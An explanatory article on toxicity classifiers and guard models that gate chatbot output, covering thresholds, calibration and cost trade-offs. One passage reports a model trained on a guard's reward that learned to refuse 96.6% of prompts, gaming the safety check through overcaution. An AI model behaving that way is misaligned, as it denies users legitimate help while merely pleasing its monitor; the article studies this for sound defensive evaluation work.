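# Toxicity classifiers as the safety gate for generated text: thresholds, ensembles and disagreement

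## What a toxicity classifier does when it guards generated text

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a piece of text, usually from 0 to 1, with a higher score for text it rates as more toxic. Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful, hateful or threatening language, though each classifier defines it more narrowly. The older classifiers were built to moderate comments at newspapers and forums, which received more than their staff could read. Engineers trained them on comments that people had already labelled. When chatbots built on large language models spread, developers ran the same classifiers on the models' output.

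The models need a check like this because they learn from huge collections of human writing, some of it abusive. Developers also train the models to avoid harmful replies. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes external classifiers as a supplement to that training, which can block or flag text without changing the model. A classifier is a gate when its output decides whether a user sees a generated text.

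### One reply on its way to the user

Suppose a user complains to a chatbot about a referee, and the model drafts a reply calling the referee a worthless idiot. Before sending the reply, the software around the model passes it to the classifier, which returns a toxicity score of 0.83. The developer has set the threshold at 0.7, and any text that scores at or above the threshold counts as toxic, so the software blocks the reply. With a threshold of 0.9, the software would have sent it.

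The developer has to make a decision at each of these steps, starting with what text to send to the classifier. The reply "Yes, all of them" is harmless after a question about whether the windows need cleaning and hateful after a slur against a nationality, so a classifier that receives only the reply cannot tell the two cases apart. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) noted in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that many existing methods looked at a single turn of dialogue, and they trained a classifier that also takes the preceding turns.

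Some classifiers return several scores, so the gate applies a small set of rules instead of a single threshold comparison. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that returns a score for each of 13 categories of harm, a yes or no for each category, and one overall flag. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* page shows how a developer might build a gate that refuses and stops if the overall flag is set, and otherwise checks whether the violence score exceeds 0.5. The gate also needs a rule for when no score arrives, since OpenAI's service can return an error instead of a result.

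The crudest way to handle a reply that fails the classifier is to block it and show nothing. Xu and colleagues instead replaced the reply. One version used a stock sentence that begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", and another offered to change the subject to one of 1,087 topics judged safe. The replacement became part of the conversation so that the model could respond naturally to whatever the user said next. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes the classifier in BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta, as a second line of defence that also switched to a canned response when it flagged a reply as unsafe.

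The remaining option is to have the model try again. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, tested this with a classifier that scores a reply token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) while the model is still writing. When the classifier flagged something, the system rolled the text back and steered the model towards a safer continuation, retrying up to five times. The share of replies that a separate judge model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% on a test set made up mostly of prompts written to draw out harmful answers. Users had to wait longer, by the time it took to generate about 70 extra tokens per reply on average.

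Most chat products display words as the model produces them, but OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only once the whole output exists. A product that relies on them must either make the user wait or display unchecked text. Token-by-token classifiers avoid the delay by checking text during generation, but they have to judge unfinished sentences, and their designers add rules to limit false alarms. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe. The base guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags one when any single token scores 0.91 or higher, or when three consecutive tokens score 0.86 or higher.

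A developer can also use a classifier to filter the user's message before it reaches the model. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card, this catches unsafe prompts before the model writes anything, while output filtering lets the model try to answer an unsafe prompt safely and blocks the response only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also led to more refusals.

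OpenAI warns in its guide that a classifier can flag a refusal if it discusses the harmful subject, and advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than to block text automatically. Xu and colleagues stress that the classifier's quality matters because too many false alarms spoil the conversation and too many misses let toxic language back in.

### Gate and evaluator

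Researchers also use the same classifiers as evaluators, to measure how toxic a model is or whether a defence works. They have the model write thousands of replies, run a classifier over them and count the verdicts. An evaluator doesn't block any text, so its errors affect the published results rather than what a user sees.

One tool often does both because the operation is identical, with text going in and a score coming out. A team that already has a classifier running has no technical reason to look for another. Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, long dominated the field and had practical advantages too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and needed no preparation of the text. Once the well-known benchmarks had adopted it, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it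 too.

One problem with using the same classifier as both gate and evaluator is that it cannot detect its own misses. Suppose a gate blocks every reply scoring 0.7 or more, and the same classifier, with the same threshold, then counts the toxic replies among those released. It will find none, however bad it is, because it will again pass every toxic reply it wrongly passed the first time. A fair test therefore needs a held-out classifier, one that played no part in building or running the defence under test.

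The Qwen Team ran into a version of this when it trained a small language model by rewarding outputs that its guard, Qwen3Guard, judged safe. Because the model might have learned only to please Qwen3Guard, the team graded it with two other evaluators, a large general-purpose Qwen model and WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI. These rated 99.7% and 100% of its replies safe, respectively. The model achieved this largely by refusing, which it did in 96.6% of cases, up from 12.9% before training. When the team revised the reward to penalise refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3% and the evaluators disagreed more, with the Qwen model rating 86.5% of replies safe and WildGuard 98.1%.

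WildGuard is more clearly independent of the Qwen judge than Qwen3Guard is. Some of Qwen3Guard's training labels came from a model closely related to the judge, so the two may well share some mistakes.

### Counting the errors

A table of counts is the quickest way to find the four quantities that describe how well a gate works. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 flags 69% of the unsafe English outputs in its in-house test and 11% of the safe ones. These figures are averages over 13 kinds of hazard, most of them unrelated to toxicity, so they serve here only as realistic numbers. Suppose a classifier with these rates guards a chatbot that writes 10,000 replies, 200 of them toxic.

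| | Flagged | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 138 | 62 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,078 | 8,722 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,216 | 8,784 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all replies that are toxic before any filtering, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The true positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of toxic replies that the classifier flags, 138 out of 200, or 69%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags, 1,078 out of 9,800, or 11%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are toxic, 138 out of 1,216, or about 11%.

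So nearly nine out of ten blocked replies were harmless, even though the classifier catches most of the toxic ones. The cause is the low prevalence. Harmless replies outnumber toxic ones by 49 to 1, and a modest error rate on a very large group produces more flags than a good detection rate on a tiny one. With π for prevalence, the relation is

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

If half of the replies were toxic, as in many test sets, the same classifier would have a precision of 86%.

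The gate in the table cut the share of toxic replies reaching users from 2% to 0.7%, but it also blocked 1,078 acceptable replies. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the developer cares about. The same classifier would do worse as an evaluator, because it would report that 12.2% of the chatbot's replies were toxic, six times the true figure.

Papers on guard models usually summarize performance as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. Like precision, F1 depends on prevalence. In the example, it is 0.19 when 2% of the replies are toxic and 0.77 when half are. A high F1 on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that a gate will work well on ordinary traffic, where toxic replies are rare.

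### The main tools at the end of 2026

Jigsaw's Perspective API opened in 2017 as a free service for moderating comments. It scores text for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Jigsaw describes toxic comments as those likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak, the API handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without publishing version numbers.

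Perspective became much more prominent in research than that original purpose would suggest. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 18 of them critiques. Of the other 223 papers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 29 used it to filter their training text, 83 compared other systems with it, and 50 used it to measure online discussion. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used the tool both to assess their models' output and to reduce harmful training data.

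Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, cites lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and offers no direct help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore an old dataset or rerun a published result to check it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which can serve as a reference but can't be used to score new text.

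**Detoxify**, which Laura Hanu built at the company Unitary, is the most used open alternative. It offers three models trained on comments that Jigsaw published for public competitions. The oldest model is also called Toxic-BERT. Hanu warns that a comment containing swear words will probably score as toxic whatever its tone or intent. The latest release, *detoxify 0.5.2* (2024), is nearly three years old. The copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from the library, so two papers that both name Toxic-BERT may not have used quite the same classifier.

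**The dialogue safety classifier** of Xu and colleagues (2020) is designed for chatbots. Crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations with bots, tried to provoke offensive replies, and labelled the replies they got. About 40% of the 78,874 utterances were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. The classifier trained on these conversations labels a message safe or unsafe, taking into account the conversation before it.

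**OpenAI's moderation endpoint** is a free service for text and images with 13 categories, including hate and harassment. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced the current model, which is based on GPT-4o. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still listed that model in June 2026, and OpenAI's example code now pairs the endpoint with a GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the endpoint's model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

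**Guard models** are language models that developers have fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most cover far more than toxicity, including weapons, fraud and self-harm. Meta's Llama Guard 4, from 2025, has 12 billion parameters and outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for any of 14 hazard categories that apply. The categories include hate but not plain rudeness, so the model might not flag the insult to the referee.

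Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard both date from 2024. *TRACE* (2026) lists 10,500 training examples for ShieldGemma and 86,759 for WildGuard. WildGuard also detects whether a response is a refusal. *SafePyramid* (2026) cites ShieldGemma 2, but that model moderates images, and *BELLS-O* (2026) was still testing the original ShieldGemma for text in June.

Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, comes in three sizes and covers 119 languages and dialects. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", which the developer can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the largest version, switching from strict to loose raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat prompts and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis prompts.

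These versions are not out of date yet. *PGuard* (2026), published in November, uses Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard as baselines. *HaloGuard 2.0*, from the same month, adds newer models, which are hardly any better. Averaged over six test sets of model responses, WildGuard has an F1 of 81.4, compared with 80.9 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and 80.2 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 guard. The largest ShieldGemma scores 65.6, although it has almost four times as many parameters as WildGuard.

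## What the score means and when it is a probability

The reply about the referee scored 0.83, but the chance that a reply with that score is toxic is often not 83%. Whether the two match depends partly on the classifier and partly on how common toxic text is where the classifier runs.

### From text to number

Detoxify and similar classifiers are fine-tuned encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a long list of numbers representing its content. A final layer multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up to a single figure z, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

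s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. A classifier with several attributes has a separate logit for each, so its scores for insult and threat need not add up to 1.

A guard model generates its verdict as a word. Just before it does so, it has a logit for every token in its vocabulary. To get a score, researchers take the logits of the two possible answers, usually "safe" and "unsafe", and ignore all the others. The softmax function turns these two into probabilities that add up to 1:

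s = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe)).

This is the sigmoid of the difference z_unsafe − z_safe, so both kinds of classifier finish with the same operation.

With a general-purpose language model, a developer can also ask for a confidence from 1 to 10. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared these stated confidences with token probabilities on six open models. The stated confidences matched the models' actual accuracy better in every case, but the token probabilities were better at separating the verdicts likely to be wrong from the rest, which matters more to a developer who wants to send doubtful cases to a human.

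The sigmoid and the softmax return a number between 0 and 1 even for a network that has learned nothing. The formulas don't ensure that this number matches how often texts with that score are toxic. Training pushes the two closer together, but a large network that already classifies its training examples correctly can keep reducing its training loss by making its logits more extreme, which moves its scores towards 0 and 1.

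### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is calibrated if, among the texts that score 0.7, about 70% are toxic, and the same holds for every other value:

P(toxic | score = s) = s.

Nobody can check a classifier's calibration on a single text, because the text is either toxic or not. Calibration depends on the collection of texts as well as the classifier, so the same classifier can be calibrated on one collection but not on another.

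The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Most papers on guard models compute it from the confidence in the verdict, which is s if the verdict is "unsafe" and 1 − s if it is "safe". With a threshold of 0.5, this confidence is never below 0.5. The researcher sorts the N verdicts into M bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct:

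ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|, summed over the bins m = 1 to M.

Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, acc_m is the share of them that were correct, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts. On 800 of them, its confidence averages 95%, but 87.5% are correct. On the other 200, its confidence averages 65%, and 55% are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8 percentage points.

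A classifier can have a low ECE and still be a poor gate. If 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, a program that ignores the text and always returns 0.02 has an ECE of zero but catches nothing. In Hu's main ranking of five models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful texts. ECE can also differ widely between harmful and harmless texts, which an average doesn't show. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless texts, had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones.

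Some papers therefore also report the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the true label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless). NLL is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so one confident mistake can outweigh many small ones.

### How well calibrated guard models are

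*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 9 guard models on 12 public benchmarks for expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on user prompts, at 14.4%. MD-Judge, which labels only responses, had the lowest on model responses, at 11.4%.

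Most of the guard models were overconfident. On one set of test prompts, the majority of verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence between 90% and 100%. MD-Judge and two guards from NVIDIA's Aegis series did not show this pattern. If hardly any texts score between 0.3 and 0.8, a developer who moves the threshold within that range will change hardly any verdicts.

Calibration also varies widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation test set. This may be partly because every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests is harmful, while only 31% of those in OpenAI's set are. A guard that leans towards "unsafe" will look well calibrated on the first set and badly calibrated on the second.

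Liu and colleagues also tried prompts that attackers had disguised to get past a model's safety training. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on them, with an ECE of 34.9%. They present this as a warning that a high F1 doesn't make the confidence reliable, which is fair, but overconfidence can't fully explain the ECE. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both figures describe the same verdicts, more than 20 of the 34.9 points must come from bins where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied.

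Calibration also varied with the chatbot. On responses to the same kind of attack, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% when the responses came from Llama 2 and 49.4% when they came from Solar. These figures are imprecise because the groups contained only 69 and 45 responses, but a developer who changes the chatbot still has reason to recheck the gate's calibration.

Newer guards are not clearly better. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen existing guards with its own guard, LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the paper's averages for six of the models. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones, without any threshold.

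| Guard | AUPRC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) | NLL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 12.7% | 1.69 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 87.7 | 11.9% | 0.40 |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 8.8% | 0.33 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the worst ECE in the table. Llama Guard 4 does worse than its predecessor on all three measures, and its NLL is so high that it must have given some wrong labels a probability near 1. These ECE figures look lower than those of Liu and colleagues, but the test sets differ, so the gap isn't evidence of progress.

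LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a response and measures how well its model can restore them, first with the label "safe" attached and then with "unsafe". The score is the sigmoid of the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Lek and colleagues point out that this is the probability of "unsafe" only if safe and unsafe texts are equally common, which is rarely true of real traffic.

*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate risk from the beginning of a response, so that a system can step in before the model finishes. Its targets come from the output distributions of the models that write the responses, and its version of expected calibration error (ECE) compares the predicted risk with those targets. Because the score forecasts where the response is heading, even a well-calibrated score may not show whether the text so far is toxic.

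### Repairing the score

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax:

s = e^(z_unsafe/T) / (e^(z_safe/T) + e^(z_unsafe/T)).

A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest NLL on a set of labelled texts. Scaling doesn't change the order of the texts or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change verdicts at other thresholds. A text with a logit difference of 4 scores 0.98 before scaling and 0.88 after scaling with T = 2, so a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would release it unless the developer lowers the threshold.

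How much fitting T helps depends on the labelled texts used. Liu and colleagues fitted T on the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous and dangerous ones that resemble them, and used that T everywhere. The original Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The gains were larger when they fitted T on just 100 examples from the same source as the test texts. On one set of prompts, the XSTest value lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while the matched value lowered it to 16.4%.

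Hu's results fit this pattern. Fitting a single temperature on half of the test items cut the general-purpose models' ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At T = 9, a raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.62, so the raw score was a poor estimate of the probability. Hu's open models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so these temperatures are weak evidence about the largest current models.

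Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. It corrects for a guard's bias toward one answer, which is present even when the message is blank. Llama Guard 3, for example, gives "safe" a probability of 90.5% when the user's message is a single space. The method divides each answer's probability by the probability the guard gives that answer for the blank message, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If Llama Guard 3 rates a prompt 80% safe and 20% unsafe, dividing gives 0.80/0.905 = 0.88 and 0.20/0.095 = 2.11, and rescaling makes the probability of "unsafe" 70%, so the method can reverse a verdict, which temperature scaling cannot do.

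Calibrating with an empty text helped most guards on prompts, though often only slightly. Llama Guard 2's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 22.9% to 20.0%, and on the disguised prompts it fell from 59.6% to 35.0%. But WildGuard's average ECE on ordinary prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. The method was a poor choice for most guards on responses, where MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that an empty text is a poor substitute for the longer exchanges that a guard processes when it classifies a response.

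They also tested batch calibration, which replaces the empty text with the guard's average output over a batch of unlabelled texts. If the guard labels most of the batch "unsafe", the method treats that as bias and corrects for it. On SimpleSafetyTests, where the correct label was always "unsafe", this raised WildGuard's ECE from 4.4% to 25.2%. Unlabelled data alone can't show whether the guard is biased towards "unsafe" or the texts are in fact unsafe.

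### What Perspective's number meant

Jigsaw told developers to read Perspective's score as a probability, so a score of 0.8 meant that 8 out of 10 readers would perceive the comment as toxic. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the score more loosely, as reflecting the impact a text may have in a conversation. Hartmann and colleagues reject the probability reading and say the score does not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how far annotators agree.

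One reason is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic. On any site where toxic comments are less common, a given score corresponds to a lower chance of toxicity.

In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between Perspective's scores and the probability that a tweet is toxic. From 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British election, they sampled 1,000, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet without seeing its score, and the majority label was final. Among tweets that scored about 0.7, the estimated probability of toxicity was only about 0.2. Perspective still ranked the tweets well. In random pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic tweet from the sample, the toxic tweet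 had the higher score about 90% of the time.

The team then fitted a smooth curve that converts a raw score into a probability. On tweets not used in the fitting, the Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Much of that improvement comes from lowering inflated scores, since no annotator labeled more than 103 of the 1,000 tweets toxic, and one labeled only 12. The recalibrated score is the probability that most of these five people would call a tweet toxic, and a different panel would have produced a different curve.

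The scale also varied with language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and their English machine translations. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores after translation, which counts against the explanation that the translation software softened the insults. On average, a moderation system would have removed about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

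Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which in English is fewer than 100 words. Jigsaw's published documentation omitted this limit. Newspaper comments are often short enough to be scored in full, but many chatbot replies are not, and an insult in the third paragraph of a long reply would have had no effect on the score.

A researcher can avoid the length limit by splitting the reply into pieces and keeping the highest score, but this changes what the score means. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors on different pieces are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-piece replies. Long replies will therefore look more toxic than short ones even if they aren't.

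### Correcting for rare toxicity

If a score is calibrated on texts of which half are toxic, Bayes' rule gives the correction for any other prevalence. Let a be the share of toxic texts that receive the score s, and b the share of harmless texts that receive it. In the balanced collection the two groups are the same size, so calibration means

s = a / (a + b), and therefore a/b = s / (1 − s).

Now let toxic texts make up a share π of the traffic. Among all texts with the score s, the toxic share is

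p = aπ / (aπ + b(1 − π)).

Replacing a/b with s / (1 − s) gives

p = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

If 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic and one reply scores 0.9, the formula gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8%, that the reply is toxic. The score is informative, because it raises the estimate from 1% to 8%, but 11 out of 12 replies with that score are not toxic.

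| Score s, calibrated at 50% | Probability of toxicity if π = 10% | Probability of toxicity if π = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% |

A text has a better than even chance of being toxic only if its score exceeds 1 − π, where π is the prevalence of toxic text. At a prevalence of 1%, the score must exceed 0.99, and an overconfident guard gives scores that high to many texts it has misclassified.

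The correction assumes that the score was calibrated on the balanced collection. If only 75% of the texts scoring 0.9 there were toxic, the right input is 0.75, and the corrected probability at a prevalence of 1% is 3% instead of 8%. For most guards in the tests above, a developer would have to repair the calibration, preferably on texts from the same chatbot, before correcting for prevalence.

The formula also assumes that only the proportions of toxic and harmless texts change in the new setting, while the texts within each class resemble those in the old one. That is doubtful when a classifier trained on newspaper comments is applied to a chatbot, whose toxic replies may be politely worded. The developer also needs to estimate π, and can't do so by counting the classifier's flags, because at a low prevalence most of them are false alarms. Labelling a sample of real outputs across the whole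 range of scores, as Vidgen and colleagues did, takes more work but directly yields probabilities that already reflect the local prevalence.

### Confidence and severity

Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only how likely a text is to be toxic, not how bad it is. "You are an idiot" is a mild insult, but nearly everyone would call it rude, so a good classifier should score it close to 1. A veiled threat might do far more harm but score only 0.5, because half of its readers would miss it.

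Hu gives an example from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups: "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." It contains no slur or swear word, and OLMo-2-7B did not flag it. Classifiers that rely on offensive vocabulary tend to be more confident about crude texts than polite ones, so a more severe text can get a lower score than a milder one.

Vidgen and colleagues warn that a doubled score does not mean the abuse is twice as strong. Averages are easy to misread in the same way. If one model's outputs average 0.2 and another's 0.1, the first model's toxic texts are not necessarily worse, because it may instead produce more toxic texts or more harmless texts that are ambiguous to the classifier.

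Perspective's score for severe toxicity is also a confidence, in this case that the text belongs in a category of very toxic comments, so it doesn't measure how severe the text is. A developer who wants to treat threats more strictly than rude remarks needs separate categories with their own thresholds, or a classifier trained to grade severity, such as FlexGuard.

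## How to choose the threshold

The developer has to choose a threshold, the score at which the gate blocks a reply. Lowering the threshold catches more toxic replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Developers use several rules to choose it, and these can give very different thresholds for the same classifier.

### The customary 0.5 and Jigsaw's higher numbers

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) describes 0.5 as the usual threshold for guard models and cites the papers that introduced Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. The number follows from the softmax formula. A score above 0.5 means that "unsafe" has a higher logit than "safe", so the guard is more likely to write "unsafe". A developer who reads only the guard's one-word verdict is in effect using a threshold of 0.5.

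If the score is a calibrated probability, a threshold of 0.5 flags every text that is more likely toxic than harmless, which produces the fewest total errors. But this total counts blocking a harmless reply as being as bad as releasing a toxic one.

Jigsaw suggested higher thresholds for Perspective, according to guidance reproduced in the product documentation of Apollo, a software vendor. Jigsaw recommended that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9, and that machine learning researchers filtering toxic text out of their data use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. Perspective sometimes gave inflated scores to comments that merely mentioned a frequently attacked group, and a low threshold removes more of these comments.

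For comment moderation, the guidance bases the threshold on staff size. A site with few moderators might publish comments scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A publisher with a large team might read every comment and spend extra time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7. According to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw said most users, including The New York Times, set the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9.

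In Jigsaw's example a moderator reads each held comment, and the guidance advises against fully automated moderation. A chatbot's gate usually acts without human review, so these numbers don't carry over directly. Some comment software also acted without review, such as the plugin described in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, which rejected any comment scoring above a default threshold of 0.8. The right threshold also depends on which attribute is scored. Discourse, which makes forum software, tells administrators that 0.7 is reasonable for Perspective's severe toxicity score, because that score is less sensitive to friendly swearing.

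Researchers also used these thresholds for purposes Jigsaw had not tested. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the published guidance was validated only on particular collections and tasks, and that many studies applied cutoffs such as 0.7 without reporting them.

### Least expected cost

If the developer can say how bad each kind of error is, the threshold follows from the two costs. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless reply, C_FN the cost of releasing a toxic one, and p the probability that a particular reply is toxic. Releasing the reply costs p × C_FN on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Blocking is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

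(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN.

Solving for p gives p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), so the best threshold is

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so the developer doesn't have to assign a monetary value to either. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad, it is 0.9.

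If Perspective's scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 would imply that wrongly blocking one comment is as bad as letting nine toxic ones through, and few moderators would agree with that. A more likely explanation for the threshold is that the scores overstated the probability of toxicity on ordinary sites. If a score is calibrated on a collection in which half the comments are toxic, but only 10% of a site's comments are, a score of 0.9 means a 50% probability of toxicity on that site. A threshold of 0.9 there treats the two errors as equally bad.

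The same correction for prevalence can turn a low probability threshold into a high score threshold. Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's replies are toxic and the developer considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The gate should then block any reply with at least a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being toxic. If the classifier's scores were calibrated on data that was 50% toxic, that probability corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

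The formula requires a calibrated probability. Without one, the developer can run the classifier on a labelled sample, try every threshold, and keep the one with the lowest total of

C_FN × (number of misses) + C_FP × (number of false alarms).

If toxic texts are more common in the sample than in real traffic, the developer first has to scale the two counts to the real proportions. This method works with any score, but the sample has to be large enough to estimate both error rates near the chosen threshold.

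### A million replies

Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are toxic and 995,000 are harmless. The developer is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier. The lower one has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and the higher one has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 0.2%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies blocked | 4,500 | 3,500 |
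| Toxic replies released | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless replies blocked | 19,900 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 18% | 64% |

Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one catches 1,000 more toxic replies but blocks 17,910 more harmless ones, or about 18 false alarms for each extra catch. The lower threshold is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 18 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who considers a miss ten times as bad would do better with the higher threshold, although the lower one, which blocks 4.4 harmless replies for every toxic one overall, would still be better than no gate.

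The better threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, the lower threshold gives a total of 19,900 + 5,000 = 24,900, and the higher one gives 1,990 + 15,000 = 16,990. With no gate at all, the total is 50,000. If a miss counts as 30, the lower threshold is better, with a total of 34,900 against 46,990.

A ratio above 18 is plausible for a chatbot that talks to children, especially if the model generates a new reply after each flag, because a false alarm then means only a short wait for the user. The ratio is probably lower for a customer service bot that replaces flagged replies with a stock sentence, because each false alarm leaves a customer without an answer, and the toxic replies the gate misses may be no worse than curt.

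The break-even ratio also depends heavily on prevalence. If 5% of the replies were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, the lower threshold would catch 10,000 more toxic replies and raise 17,100 more false alarms. It would then be worth using if a miss was at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. An attack that makes the chatbot produce more toxic replies would therefore justify a lower threshold for as long as the attack lasted.

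### Highest F1

Researchers who compare classifiers usually have no figures for how harmful it is to miss a toxic text compared with blocking a harmless one. Instead, they often try every threshold on a labelled validation set and keep the one with the highest F1. This is reasonable for a benchmark, where the aim is to compare classifiers fairly, but maximizing F1 implies a weighting of the two errors that a developer may not agree with.

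F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × TP / (flagged + toxic),

where TP is the number of toxic texts flagged, "flagged" is the number of all texts flagged, and "toxic" is the number of all toxic texts. Flagging one more text, which has probability p of being toxic, adds 2p to the top on average and 1 to the bottom. That raises the fraction only if 2p is greater than the current F1. So with a calibrated score, the best threshold for F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier with a maximum F1 of 0.8 should have a threshold of 0.4. The answer can never exceed 0.5, however much the developer dislikes false alarms.

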